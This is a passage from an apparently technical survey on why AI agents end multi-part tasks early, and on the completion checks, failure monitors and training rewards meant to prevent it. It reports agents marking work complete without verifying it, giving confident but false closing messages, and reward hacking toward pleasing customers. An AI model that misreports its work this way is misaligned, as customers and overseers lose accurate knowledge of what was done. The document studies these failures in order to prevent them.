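Models can also stop early because they are running out of context space. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, and that starting fresh sessions was the remedy. It cites this remedy as a workaround that can become outdated as models improve. For agents whose software shortens the history automatically, Anthropic recommends telling the model so and instructing it never to stop early because of the remaining space.

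Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build the basic pattern in an evening with a script and a file. Google and Anthropic sell more robust versions. Anthropic's accounts of the feature list are engineering reports that don't give success rates for agents with and without the list, so they are weaker evidence than the phone or shop experiments.

Anthropic reports that agents often marked features as complete without trying them the way a user would, for example after running a small code test but never opening the page. This weakness applies to any task list. Anthropic's later design has a separate agent evaluate the work.

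## Checks that decide whether the agent may stop

An agent with a task list can still mark an address as corrected without changing it, and then close the conversation. With a completion check, the agent can only propose to finish, and something outside its judgement determines whether the episode may end as complete. If work is missing, the software sends the agent back to do it, ideally with a note of what remains.

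### From a "done" word to a check of the records

Suppose the agent has returned the water bottle, forgotten the address, and now wants to finish. Four kinds of stopping signal handle this differently:

| Stopping signal | What happens to the forgotten address |
|---|---|
| The agent writes "done" | The episode ends |
| The agent reviews its own work | It may overlook the address again |
| A second model reads the conversation | It may notice, or may believe a confident closing message |
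| A program compares the records with a list of requirements | It finds the gap, if the address is on the list |

Coding agents already use several of these checks. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes a command that keeps Codex working toward an objective for hours. The user should define in advance what "done" means and which commands prove it, but Codex still judges its own work and stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition".

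Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has a `/goal` command, but in its version a separate small model decides whether the goal has been met. After each turn, this model returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" with a short reason, which guides the agent's next turn if work remains. The model reads only the conversation and can't run commands, so Anthropic advises users to choose a condition that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that finishes without errors. Developers who want a stricter check can have a script run whenever the agent finishes a turn.

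A judge can also fail to give a usable answer. The OpenHands goal loop treats an unreadable verdict as "not complete", so a formatting error can't end the work early. The error could still prolong the work, so such a loop also needs a limit.

### Evidence-Carrying Termination

*When May an Agent Stop?* proposes a check with no language model in it, called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). It uses three records:

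- The contract, R, lists the answers that the task requires and what counts as evidence for each. The agent can't write or change it during the run.
- The ledger, E, is a log of tool results. Each entry, called a receipt, records which call produced a value, whether the call succeeded, and which entity and dates it covers.
- The certificate, C, is the agent's proposal to finish. For every required answer, it gives a value, the receipts that support it, and the operation that turns those receipts into the value. The operation must come from a fixed set, which includes copying, adding and sorting.

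When the agent submits a certificate, a program goes through these steps:

1. Confirm that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, by comparing digital fingerprints of the records.
2. Confirm that every required answer is present, with no forbidden extras and no conflicting entries.
3. For each answer, confirm that the cited receipts exist and come from successful, validated calls.
4. Confirm that there are enough receipts and that they cover the right entity and period.
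5. Confirm that the contract allows the stated operation.
6. Redo the operation and compare the result with the agent's value.

The program returns "complete" only if the certificate passes every step. If any step fails, it returns "continue" with a code for the reason. It also returns "continue" if it crashes.

A "complete" verdict guarantees only that the program could rebuild each required answer from the log. The log could still be wrong if the software that turns tool results into receipts records them incorrectly, and the contract could leave something out.

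### The water bottle example with ECT

ECT's test tasks ask for information, such as a total or a ranking, so only the refund amount fits the method directly. Covering the two database changes takes an adaptation, in which the contract treats the final state of each order as an answer:

| Required answer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The return is registered | A successful result from the return tool, for the bottle's order |
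| The second order has the new address | A lookup of that order after the change |
| The refund is $54.04 | The amount in the return tool's result |

If the agent submits a certificate with only the return and the refund, step 2 fails because the address is missing. If the agent adds the new address but cites its original lookup of the order, step 6 fails because that receipt contains the old address. If the agent has changed the wrong order, step 4 fails. Once the agent has made the right change and looked up the order again, the program returns "complete".

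In τ-bench, the check also has to run before the simulated customer sees the agent's closing message, because the customer ends the conversation. Even under the stricter stop rule from Shi and colleagues, the customer may leave once the agent says everything is complete. The software can't hold back every message, because the agent needs to ask for details and approval along the way. One solution is to give the agent a separate "finish" tool. But an agent could still write "You're all set, anything else?" as an ordinary message, so the software would have to recognise closing messages like that too.

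### 288 faulty snapshots

In the first ECT experiment, each method had to decide from recorded situations whether the agent could stop. The final test had 36 synthetic tasks, each with one finished version and eight faulty ones, giving 288 faulty snapshots. One faulty version lacked a required answer. In others, the evidence concerned the wrong entity, or a tool call that appeared successful contained an error.

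| Method | Faulty snapshots accepted as complete (of 288) | Finished snapshots not accepted (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" word | 252 | 0 |
| Self-check | 252 | 0 |
| Existing critic (main comparator) | 252 | 0 |
| Model that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 |

The gap between 0 and 252 overstates ECT's advantage. The main comparator judged all of these snapshots by permissive built-in rules, without consulting a language model, and accepted seven of the eight faults in every task. The faults also closely match what ECT checks, as acknowledged in the study, so the zero mostly confirms that the program works as designed. The model that read the full record is a stronger comparator. It accepted 19% of the faulty snapshots and rejected half of the finished ones.

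In a further test without the step that looks for missing answers, ECT accepted all 36 snapshots in which one was missing, because the remaining answers were correct and well supported. ECT's ability to catch a forgotten sub-task, and so prevent premature termination, therefore depends almost entirely on the list of requirements.

### Live runs

In the second experiment, agents began from the finished and recoverably incomplete starting points described earlier, and they could respond to the verdict and keep working. The main analysis covers 22 tasks, with three runs of each task per starting point, so each method had 66 runs from each type. A completion is supported if the evidence backs every required answer.

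| Method | Premature stops (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | False continuations (of 66) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Critic with its usual controller (main comparator) | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Model that reads the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

The zero in the ECT row is again close to guaranteed, because the experiment counts unsupported stops, which ECT doesn't allow. The completions are more informative. ECT's lead of five over the main comparator is small, with a 95% interval from 0 to 9 percentage points, but it shows that the strictness didn't reduce completions.

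ECT also produced little extra completed work. If all 66 runs from a finished point ended in a supported completion, ECT completed 31 of the 66 runs from an unfinished point and the comparator completed 26. In the other 35, the agent using ECT neither stopped without support nor finished the job. The check mostly turned false endings into openly unfinished runs. That is still an improvement, since a shop can hand an unfinished request to a human, but the address stays wrong until someone corrects it.

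On average, each ECT run used 0.90 more turns and 4,653 more tokens than the main comparator, took 2.3 seconds longer, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. A shop would probably accept that to avoid sending a parcel to the wrong address.

### When a check refuses finished work

A false continuation occurs when a check sends the agent back to work although nothing remains to be done. The model that read the full record made this error in 21 of 66 finished runs (32%).

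Early stops are much rarer in practice than in the experiment, so this error rate would make a larger share of the critic's refusals wrong. Suppose that 10% of an agent's proposals to finish are premature, and that the critic's rates per run also hold per proposal. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would refuse about 73 of the 100 premature ones and about 286 of the 900 good ones, so about four out of five refusals would be wrong.

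In a coding task, a false continuation may only make the agent run the tests again. In the shop, the agent might ask the customer to approve the same return twice, or look for something else to change. It might also get stuck in a loop, repeatedly telling the critic that the work is complete. Claude Code stops such a loop if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool. It then returns control to the user, with the goal still recorded as open.

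### Where the list of requirements comes from

The main objection to ECT is that it needs a correct contract. If the contract omits the address, ECT returns "complete" while the parcel is still going to the old house. The experiments used synthetic tasks with contracts fixed in advance and no simulated customer. In a conversation, the customer may mention the address only after the return, or change their mind about the bottle. "Complete" then covers only the requests made so far, so the software has to update the contract and repeat the check after every new request.

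A language model could write the list of checks, but it may leave things out. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) reports this problem in coding tasks. A model turned each goal into a series of steps with tests, and the agent could report "done" only after the software ran the tests and they passed. In early trials, all three false successes came from faulty lists. One goal required a program to reject five kinds of unsafe file path, but the list combined them into a single test, which the agent passed with a one-line check.

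Deng then added an audit that checks the list before work starts. A short script looks for file names and other requirements in the goal that have no matching test, and a language model looks for subtler gaps. In 1,050 runs per system, false successes fell to 0.95%. The rate was 25.05% for StateFlow, a similar system that doesn't enforce the tests, and 8.10% for Reflexion, in which the agent reflects on its mistakes and tries again.

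Of Deng's 1,050 runs, 928 stalled, and in 866 of those the audit had rejected the list before the agent did anything. The system solved none of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs. StateFlow succeeded in 293 runs, more than three times as many as Deng's system. Deng's system was wrong about 11% of the time when it reported "done", compared with 47% for StateFlow, but a shop couldn't use an agent that declines most requests. Shop requests are simpler than software repairs, so fewer lists might fail the audit, but nobody has tested this.

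Other systems return to the original request after the planned steps, which can catch anything the first plan missed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager chooses the next sub-task, an executor carries it out, and a read-only auditor inspects the resulting files or screens. The manager, which can't see the files itself, then compares the audited results with the original task. The executor's claim alone is never enough to mark something as completed.

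With Qwen 3.7-Plus, this setup raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a test of computer work, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on a set of command-line tasks. The setup used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on the command-line tasks. These gains don't show the effect of the audit alone, because the executor also worked on smaller sub-tasks and started each with a fresh context.

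*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with changing requests. The researchers built a service robot that keeps track of pending work when a user interrupts and can check its results against the original goal before declaring success. A simulated user gave the robot 164 tasks, most of which involved guiding someone to several places in a building. With two different models, it completed the task and gave satisfactory service in 84.8% and 91.5% of cases, compared with 75.0% and 72.6% for a simpler agent. However, only 15 cases included an interruption, and the researchers compared whole systems, so the contribution of the final check is unknown.

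A shop could use a standing requirement to cover parts of a task that the customer never mentions, such as Mei Patel's other order. Whenever an agent corrects the address in a customer's profile, the software would look for pending orders with the old address and add a question about them to the list.

### When stopping with work left is right

If the second order has already shipped, no certificate can show the new address on it, and a check that can return only "complete" or "continue" would keep sending the agent back. ECT's design leaves this case to a separate decision, "stuck", which needs its own rule for whether any way forward remains, because a failed check doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Similarly, the manager in LongHorizon-Harness can declare the work blocked when no permitted action would help, or ask the user for information or authorisation.

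An agent can also be right to stop with work left when the shop's policy forbids part of a request, or when only the customer can decide something, such as which card should receive the refund.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise such situations. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that are identical except for one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because information is missing or a tool has failed. Stopping without an explanation doesn't count. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, would get no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

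Some agents acted first and recognised the problem afterwards. One cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and then told the user that rebooking had failed. Yusuf Rossi's agent made the same kind of mistake with the only exchange allowed on his order. A check on the closing message comes too late to prevent these mistakes, so the software also needs a check before any action that can't be undone.

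### Impossible requests in AppWorld-UL

An agent often has more work to do after reporting that something is impossible. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) adapts AppWorld's tasks so that agents have to consult a simulated user. In one task, the user wants to forward an announcement to an email address that doesn't exist. The agent should report the problem, get the right address from the user, and then send the email. An agent that stops after reporting the problem fails, because the score depends on the revised goal.

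The benchmark has 516 tasks. Some are impossible as stated, some leave out a necessary detail, some require approval, and 210 combine these difficulties. The simulated user answers from a fixed set of facts. The researchers reviewed 312 of its answers and found only 4 wrong.

| Tasks | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Impossible as stated | 61.8% |
| Combined difficulties | 35.7% |
| All 516 tasks | 48.6% |

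Claude Opus 4.7 achieved all three scores, and GPT-5.5 matched it on the impossible tasks. When GPT-5.5 received all the user's information at the start, its overall success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1%. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what to ask.

Chen and colleagues describe some agents that never noticed the problem and others that noticed it and invented the missing information. Some asked a good question and got a useful answer, but then forgot earlier requirements. In the shop, an agent might learn that the second order has shipped, arrange a new delivery with the customer, and forget to state the refund for the bottle. The list should therefore keep the old items when the customer revises one of them.

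### Abandoning runs that will probably fail

A developer may also want to stop a run because it is unlikely to succeed. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small monitor models on recordings of earlier coding runs to recognise failing ones. After 5 steps, and every 3 steps after that, the monitor reads the agent's last three actions and their results and estimates the chance of failure. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software ends the run.

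With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor kept 99.0% of the runs that would have succeeded and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It stopped only 5% of the failing runs. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the same threshold lowered the cost per solved task by 24.2% but kept only 72.2% of the runs that would have succeeded. The monitor prematurely ended the other 40 of those 144 runs.

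Whether a monitor saves money depends on three fractions. Let g be the share of the agent's running costs that early stops avoid, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r the share of successful runs lost. Then

new cost per solved task / old cost per solved task = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

so the monitor pays for itself only if g is greater than m + r. Claude Opus 5 was better at predicting failure than the small models but too expensive for the job. When it monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it avoided 16.0% of the running costs, added 44.9% for monitoring, and lost 4.3% of the successes:

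(1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) ≈ 1.35

The cost per solved task rose by about 35%.

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that run on a laptop. Its monitor uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, the length of its output and how much it repeats itself. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the monitor cut the energy wasted on failed runs by 15–20% and lost less than 5% of the successes. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it did no better than simple baselines. Stopping too eagerly could increase the waste, because it also wastes the energy already used by runs that would have succeeded.

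These results don't transfer easily to customer service. A developer can throw away a half-finished patch and try again, but a customer whose bottle is on its way back still needs the right address on the other parcel. The cost per solved task also leaves out what a lost success is worth to the customer. Pham and colleagues suggest salvaging partial work, for example by restarting from a saved point or passing it to another model. In a shop, the natural equivalent is handing the task to a human, with a record of what the agent has done.

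### Recording "stopped, with this undone"

A check can produce that record if it allows each item to end in more than one way. LongHorizon-Harness marks every item as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and links it to evidence. Combined with ECT's contract, this gives a third verdict for the water bottle example when the second order has already shipped:

| Sub-task | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
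| Return the bottle | Completed | Result from the return tool |
| Correct the address on the second order | Blocked | Lookup shows that the order has shipped |
| State the refund | Completed | Message to the customer contains $54.04 |

Verdict: stopped, with the address undone.

Under this rule, no item could be pending or untrusted when the conversation ends, and a blocked item would need evidence just as a completed one does. An agent that writes "I cannot change the address" while the order is still pending would fail the check, because the order lookup contradicts that claim. ECT already has a small precedent for this. In some of its tasks, the requested data doesn't exist, and the certificate has to show that all the relevant values are missing.

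If the agent is waiting for a human decision, the record should include the question and who has to answer it. If a monitor ended the run, the record should list that as the reason and leave the unfinished items as pending, since a prediction of failure isn't evidence that the work is impossible. That run would count as abandoned rather than properly stopped, and someone else should take over the work.

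The customer also needs to know what the agent didn't do. *CRAB-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that book trips, requires in its scoring that an agent that has booked only part of a trip offer the customer a transfer to a human before the conversation ends. In the shop, the closing message could come directly from the record: "Your bottle's return is registered and you will get $54.04 back. I couldn't change the address on your other order because it has already shipped. Would you like me to transfer you to a colleague?"

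## Training agents to finish every part

Task lists and completion checks catch omissions while the agent is running, whereas training changes the model itself so that it goes on to the address after returning the bottle, without a reminder. Developers can train the model to imitate conversations in which an agent completed every part of the task, or let it practise on a simulated customer and reward it according to the results.

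### Imitating complete conversations

To train an agent by imitation, developers collect successful conversations and split each into examples of what the agent did next at a given point. The model learns to predict that next message or tool call. If every conversation in the collection is complete, closing messages appear only after the last part is done.

The model can still learn the wrong rule, because the closing message in these conversations follows both the last part of the request and a successful tool call. If the model learns to close after any successful tool call, it will close after the return. The conversations also include no examples of an early closing message going wrong.

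In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal (2026) trained agents by imitation on 157 invented shopping and account requests. Language models simulated the customer and the company's tools. Another model maintained a "proxy state", a running record of what a real database would contain, and a judge compared this record with the desired result. The researchers ran each request ten times and kept only the runs that the judge passed.

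Before training, Qwen3-30B completed 65.6% of runs on 51 unseen requests. Training it to imitate its own successful runs raised this to 67.1%, a gain that could be due to chance. Training it to imitate GPT-5's successful runs raised the rate to 77.3%, probably because GPT-5 could complete requests that the smaller model could not. The gain was largest in conversations of five or more turns, where the completion rate rose from 42.8% to 69.4%. Long conversations often have more parts, so the trained agent may have skipped fewer parts, but the study measured only overall success.

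The filter may also have let some unfinished conversations into the training data as successes. In a sample of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all agreed in about 83% of cases on whether the goal was met.

Training an agent by imitation can make it worse at unfamiliar tasks. In *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-14B's success rate on the τ²-bench telecom tasks fell from 29.9% to 23.5% after it was trained to imitate about 2,000 conversations from nine other settings. The researchers attribute the drop to habits specific to the training data.

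### Practising on a simulated customer

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Most of the work described here uses a method called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

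Suppose an agent attempts the water bottle request eight times. It completes the whole request in three attempts and closes the conversation after the return in the other five. If a complete request earns one point, each success gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The agent becomes less likely to close the conversation after the return, which imitation doesn't teach directly. The failures also penalize the return itself, which the agent handled correctly, but the successes reward the same return and cancel the penalty.

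### When partial credit makes stopping pay

Some rewards can instead teach an agent to stop early. Suppose an agent has finished two of three parts. Attempting the third would take ten more steps, each with a penalty of 0.02, and the attempt would have a 30% chance of success.

| Reward | Value of stopping | Average value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| One third of a point per part | 0.67 | 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.57 |
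| One point for the whole request | 0 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.10 |

The table leaves out the penalty for earlier steps, which is the same either way. With partial credit, continuing gains 0.1 on average but carries a penalty of 0.2, so the agent does better by stopping. If the agent earns a point only for finishing the whole task, the average gain rises to 0.3 and continuing is worthwhile. The third part is worth attempting when its chance of success is above 60% with partial credit, or above 20% with a point only for the whole task.

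A bonus for finishing everything can repair partial credit. If the bonus is b, continuing pays when

0.3 × (1/3 + b) > 0.2

which requires b to be more than a third of a point. Another repair is to charge for extra steps only when the agent finishes, since partial credit without a step cost never makes stopping the better choice in this example.

Two recent reward formulas do roughly this. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), a completed task earns 1 point, minus 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, but never less than 0.3. An unfinished task earns at most 0.3, in proportion to the required actions the agent has made, with no charge for length. If the agent has made two of three required actions by step 12, stopping is worth 0.2. Ten more steps with a 30% chance of success are worth

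0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

so it should continue, provided it doesn't repeat the same call four times, which reduces the reward to zero.

*CrossEnv* (2026) awards up to 0.85 for progress, 0.10 for finishing everything and up to 0.05 for finishing quickly. If a task has three equal parts and the agent has finished two, a 30% chance of finishing the third adds at least 0.3 × (0.85/3 + 0.10), or about 0.115, to its expected reward. The main penalty for trying is 0.01 per invalid action, so the agent would have to take about a dozen invalid actions before stopping became the better choice.

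Neither repair teaches an agent when to give up. Some of the training tasks in *Bench2Robust* are impossible, but its reward has no positive term for recognising that they are. A τ-bench-style reward can credit correct refusals, because an agent that refuses to change a shipped order leaves the database in the right state and receives the reward.

### When every attempt fails

All-or-nothing reward has its own weakness. If all eight attempts at a task score zero, every attempt equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. For an agent that completes a task with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts all fail is

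(1 − p)^G

*Tev* (2026) calculates that with eight attempts per group, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 66% of groups, and those groups are wasted. The share rises to 92% at a 1% success rate and falls to 6% at 30%. Even when one attempt succeeds, the model learns little from the seven failures, because an attempt that missed only the address gets the same negative advantage as one that did nothing.

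The problem is common. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 76% to 81% of groups had no difference in outcome at the start of training on τ²-bench. In *Bench2Robust*, 38% of training tasks would have had no difference in outcome without partial credit.

The main argument for rewarding parts of a task is that an all-or-nothing reward gives a weaker training signal as the number of parts grows. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) tested this on bundles of independent puzzles, which resemble a compound request whose parts don't affect one another. If the agent solves each of n puzzles with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of all-or-nothing training is proportional to p^(n/2). At p = 0.5, going from three puzzles to ten makes the ratio about eleven times smaller. Crediting each solved puzzle to the turn that solved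 it worked better than rewarding the whole bundle or the fraction solved, and the advantage grew with the number of puzzles.

Partial credit seems most useful early in training, when complete successes are rare. Once the agent regularly finishes some attempts, rewarding it for completing the whole request can teach it to attempt the last part too.

### One point for the whole task: MUA-RL

*MUA-RL* gives an agent a point only if it completes the whole task. Qwen3 models of three sizes attempted each of the 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench eight times, with GPT-4o playing the customer.

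The researchers removed τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain information, because it interfered with learning to use the tools. In the water bottle example, an agent could therefore earn the full point by making both database changes, and this training would give it no reason to do the third part, stating the refund amount.

For the telephone tasks, which were not in the reinforcement learning data, the study also reports the average share of required conditions that the agent met. With Qwen3-14B, this rose from 46.6% before any training to 54.3% after all of it, while complete success rose from 29.9% to 33.4%. These numbers imply that failed runs met about 24% of the conditions before training and 31% after. The measure doesn't distinguish parts that the agent never tried from parts that it got wrong.

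The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B look more impressive, rising from 23.7% to 45.1%, but the 23.7% is hard to believe. The same model completed 24.8% of the tasks, and a completed task meets all its conditions, so the average share of conditions met can't be below 24.8%.

During training, the agents also transferred fewer customers to a human. Some of those transfers may have been premature, but the study doesn't report how many were justified.

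### Rewards for useful questions: InfoPO and SpeakRL

*InfoPO* adds a reward for each turn that brings useful information. After the customer replies, the training software compares how likely the agent's next action is with the reply and with the reply hidden:

turn reward = average of [log P(next action, given the reply) − log P(next action, reply hidden)]

The method averages over the action's tokens. If the customer supplies the new house number, the right address change becomes much more likely, so asking for the number gets a high reward. Replying "you're welcome" would probably get little. The method gives this reward more weight when all attempts at a task have similar outcomes.

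GPT-4o-mini simulated the customer. InfoPO's gains on τ²-bench were modest. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best competing training method came within about 1.3 points of it in each domain. Conversations became shorter during training. Kong and colleagues interpret this as less redundancy, which fits the higher success rate, but they did not count dropped sub-tasks.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) rewarded an agent only for the format and quality of its clarification questions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the questions and also simulated the customer in the tests, where a request could combine a hotel, a restaurant and a table booking. Although the reward did not measure task success, success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, compared with 28.8% after imitation training. Training on pairs of conversations with and without the needed question reached 45.7%, so the benefit may come from learning to ask rather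 than from reinforcement learning.

The study measured overall success and the number of turns. A good question could have revealed Mei Patel's second wrong address. But an agent that asks excellent questions about the bottle can still forget to make an address change that needs no clarification.

### Checklist rewards

A checklist gives an agent credit for the parts it finishes, without needing a database. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write yes-or-no questions for each turn of a recorded conversation, with weights that add up to one. For the water bottle request, these could be whether the agent called the return tool, corrected the address and stated $54.04. A smaller model answered the questions during training. Some items were mandatory, and if the agent missed one, the attempt ended before the customer's next message.

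The researchers tried assigning credit to single steps, to turns, and to the whole conversation. Credit for single steps produced the fastest early progress, but training then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to errors by the judge and the simulated tools, which affect training more often when credit is assigned to smaller units. Their final version adds up the results of the detailed checklist into one score for the whole conversation.

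The customer's messages came from the recorded conversation, so no simulated customer could leave early or remind the agent of a forgotten part. This removes one source of noise, but the agent gets no practice with a customer who reacts to what it does.

| Study | Model | Success before → after | Measured dropped parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUA-RL* | Qwen3-32B | Shop 50.2% → 67.3%; telephone 24.8% → 28.3% | Only the share of conditions met, on telephone tasks |
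| Kong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Shop 13.1% → 18.8%; telephone 14.4% → 18.1% | No |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Travel bookings 25.6% → 46.2% | No |
| Chuang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | PayPal requests 65.6% → 77.3% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | An 8B model | τ²-bench average 18.6% → 26.8% | No |

The shop and telephone scores come from τ²-bench. The "before" score for the checklist study was measured after a first round of imitation learning. Further imitation learning on the data used for reinforcement learning left the score at 18.4%, so the checklist reward did contribute to the gain. The gains can't be compared between rows because the tests, customers and starting models all differ.

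*AgentRobustBench* (2026) comes closer to counting early stops. It gave agents tools with temporary faults and recorded failures in which the agent wrote something like "please try again later" instead of retrying. An agent trained under normal conditions did this in 380 of 808 failures (47.0%), and one trained with varied faults and conditions did it in about 240 of 702 (34.2%). The second agent gave up less often, but its failures from a wrong tool call were higher, at about 462 compared with 428.

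### When the simulated customer leaves during training

When a simulated user ends a conversation too early, training can penalise the agent for correct behaviour. Suppose the agent handles all eight attempts at a task correctly, but in one of them the customer sends "yes" and the stop token together, as in Yusuf's speaker swap. That attempt scores 0 and the others score 1, so its advantage is about −2.6 while each of the others gets about +0.4. Training then makes that correct conversation less likely. Without the simulator's error, all eight attempts would have scored 1 and the agent would have learned nothing from them.

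Early stops hurt careful agents most, so they don't average out over many groups as random errors largely would. Suppose careful attempts would succeed 90% of the time, and attempts that skip the confirmation 85%. If the customer leaves too early in 10% of the careful attempts, their success rate drops to 81%, and training favours skipping the confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy.

No available study measures how much training is distorted when simulated users end conversations too early. Palumbo et al. and Kantharuban and Mueller dealt with simulator errors only in evaluations. Repairing the stop rule before training takes little effort and would probably help. Developers could also discard the affected attempts, and the judge used by Chuang et al. already labels failures caused by the customer separately. Training agents to imitate successful runs is less vulnerable, since a conversation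 unfairly marked as failed drops out of the training data.

A less obvious problem arises when the simulated customer is too helpful. If it always reminds the agent about the address, an agent that forgets the address loses no reward apart from any penalty for extra steps, so training does little to correct the mistake. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *MIMESIS* that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users, but in 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the user. They then trained agents on a simulator built to behave more like real people. When tested with nine other simulated users, these agents averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

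The choice of simulator also affected which assistants real people preferred. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied only the simulator used in training and asked 283 participants to compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained against a role-playing model beat the original in 51% of comparisons, which was not a detectable gain. The one trained against a model fitted to human messages beat it in 58%. Neither study counted dropped sub-tasks, so the effect of reminders on forgetting is still unknown.

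### Learning to write closings that please the customer

If the reward depends on the final database, falsely telling the customer "you're all set" doesn't raise it. The risk arises when the reward depends on how the customer or a judge rates the conversation. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a model generates the customer's messages and the tool results and determines when the conversation ends. A prompted model then sets the reward from the conversation history. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the reward is the simulated user's own rating, averaged over the turns. A confident closing message could raise either reward even if the address is still wrong.

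The closest evidence comes from FACA, a method Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. The simulated customer privately labels each of its reactions +1 if it confirms, closes the conversation or supplies requested information, and −1 if it challenges the agent or asks for clarification. The software compares these labels between attempts and adds the result, at half weight, to the advantage from the verified outcome.

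Suppose all eight attempts at the water bottle request fail, so the outcome gives no signal. In four, a confident closing message leads the customer to leave. In the other four, a more honest message prompts the customer to challenge the agent about the address, which the agent then enters incorrectly. At that turn, the confident messages get +0.5 and the more honest ones get −0.5, so training makes the misleading closing more likely. In this study, 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one had no outcome signal, though these include groups in which every attempt succeeded.

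Favourable reactions rose from 70% to 83% during training, which could mean better service, more pleasing messages or both. The agents did not merely learn to please, because their average success on the τ-bench family was also higher than with training on outcomes alone, at 40.6% versus 34.7% for Qwen3-8B and 52.7% versus 42.5% for Qwen3-14B.

The gains were largest on telephone tasks, where the customer can see whether a repair worked. On shop tasks, where the customer has to rely on what the agent says, results got worse in three of six comparisons. This pattern would be expected if customer satisfaction is a poor sign of finished work on shop tasks, but the researchers did not count false closing messages in those tasks.

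With the larger model, agents trained only on outcomes failed 121 times on telephone tasks that the FACA agent completed. In 96 of these failures, the agent made too many tool errors, and in the other 25 it stopped without completing the task. There is no matching count for the FACA agent's own failures, so it is unclear whether the method reduced early stopping overall.

The researchers kept the weight on reactions low to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended work, but they say this doesn't eliminate the risk. There is no direct evidence yet that agents learn to talk simulated customers into leaving early. Researchers could test for this by checking closing messages against the database, both before and after training, and counting how often the customer left satisfied with part of the task undone.
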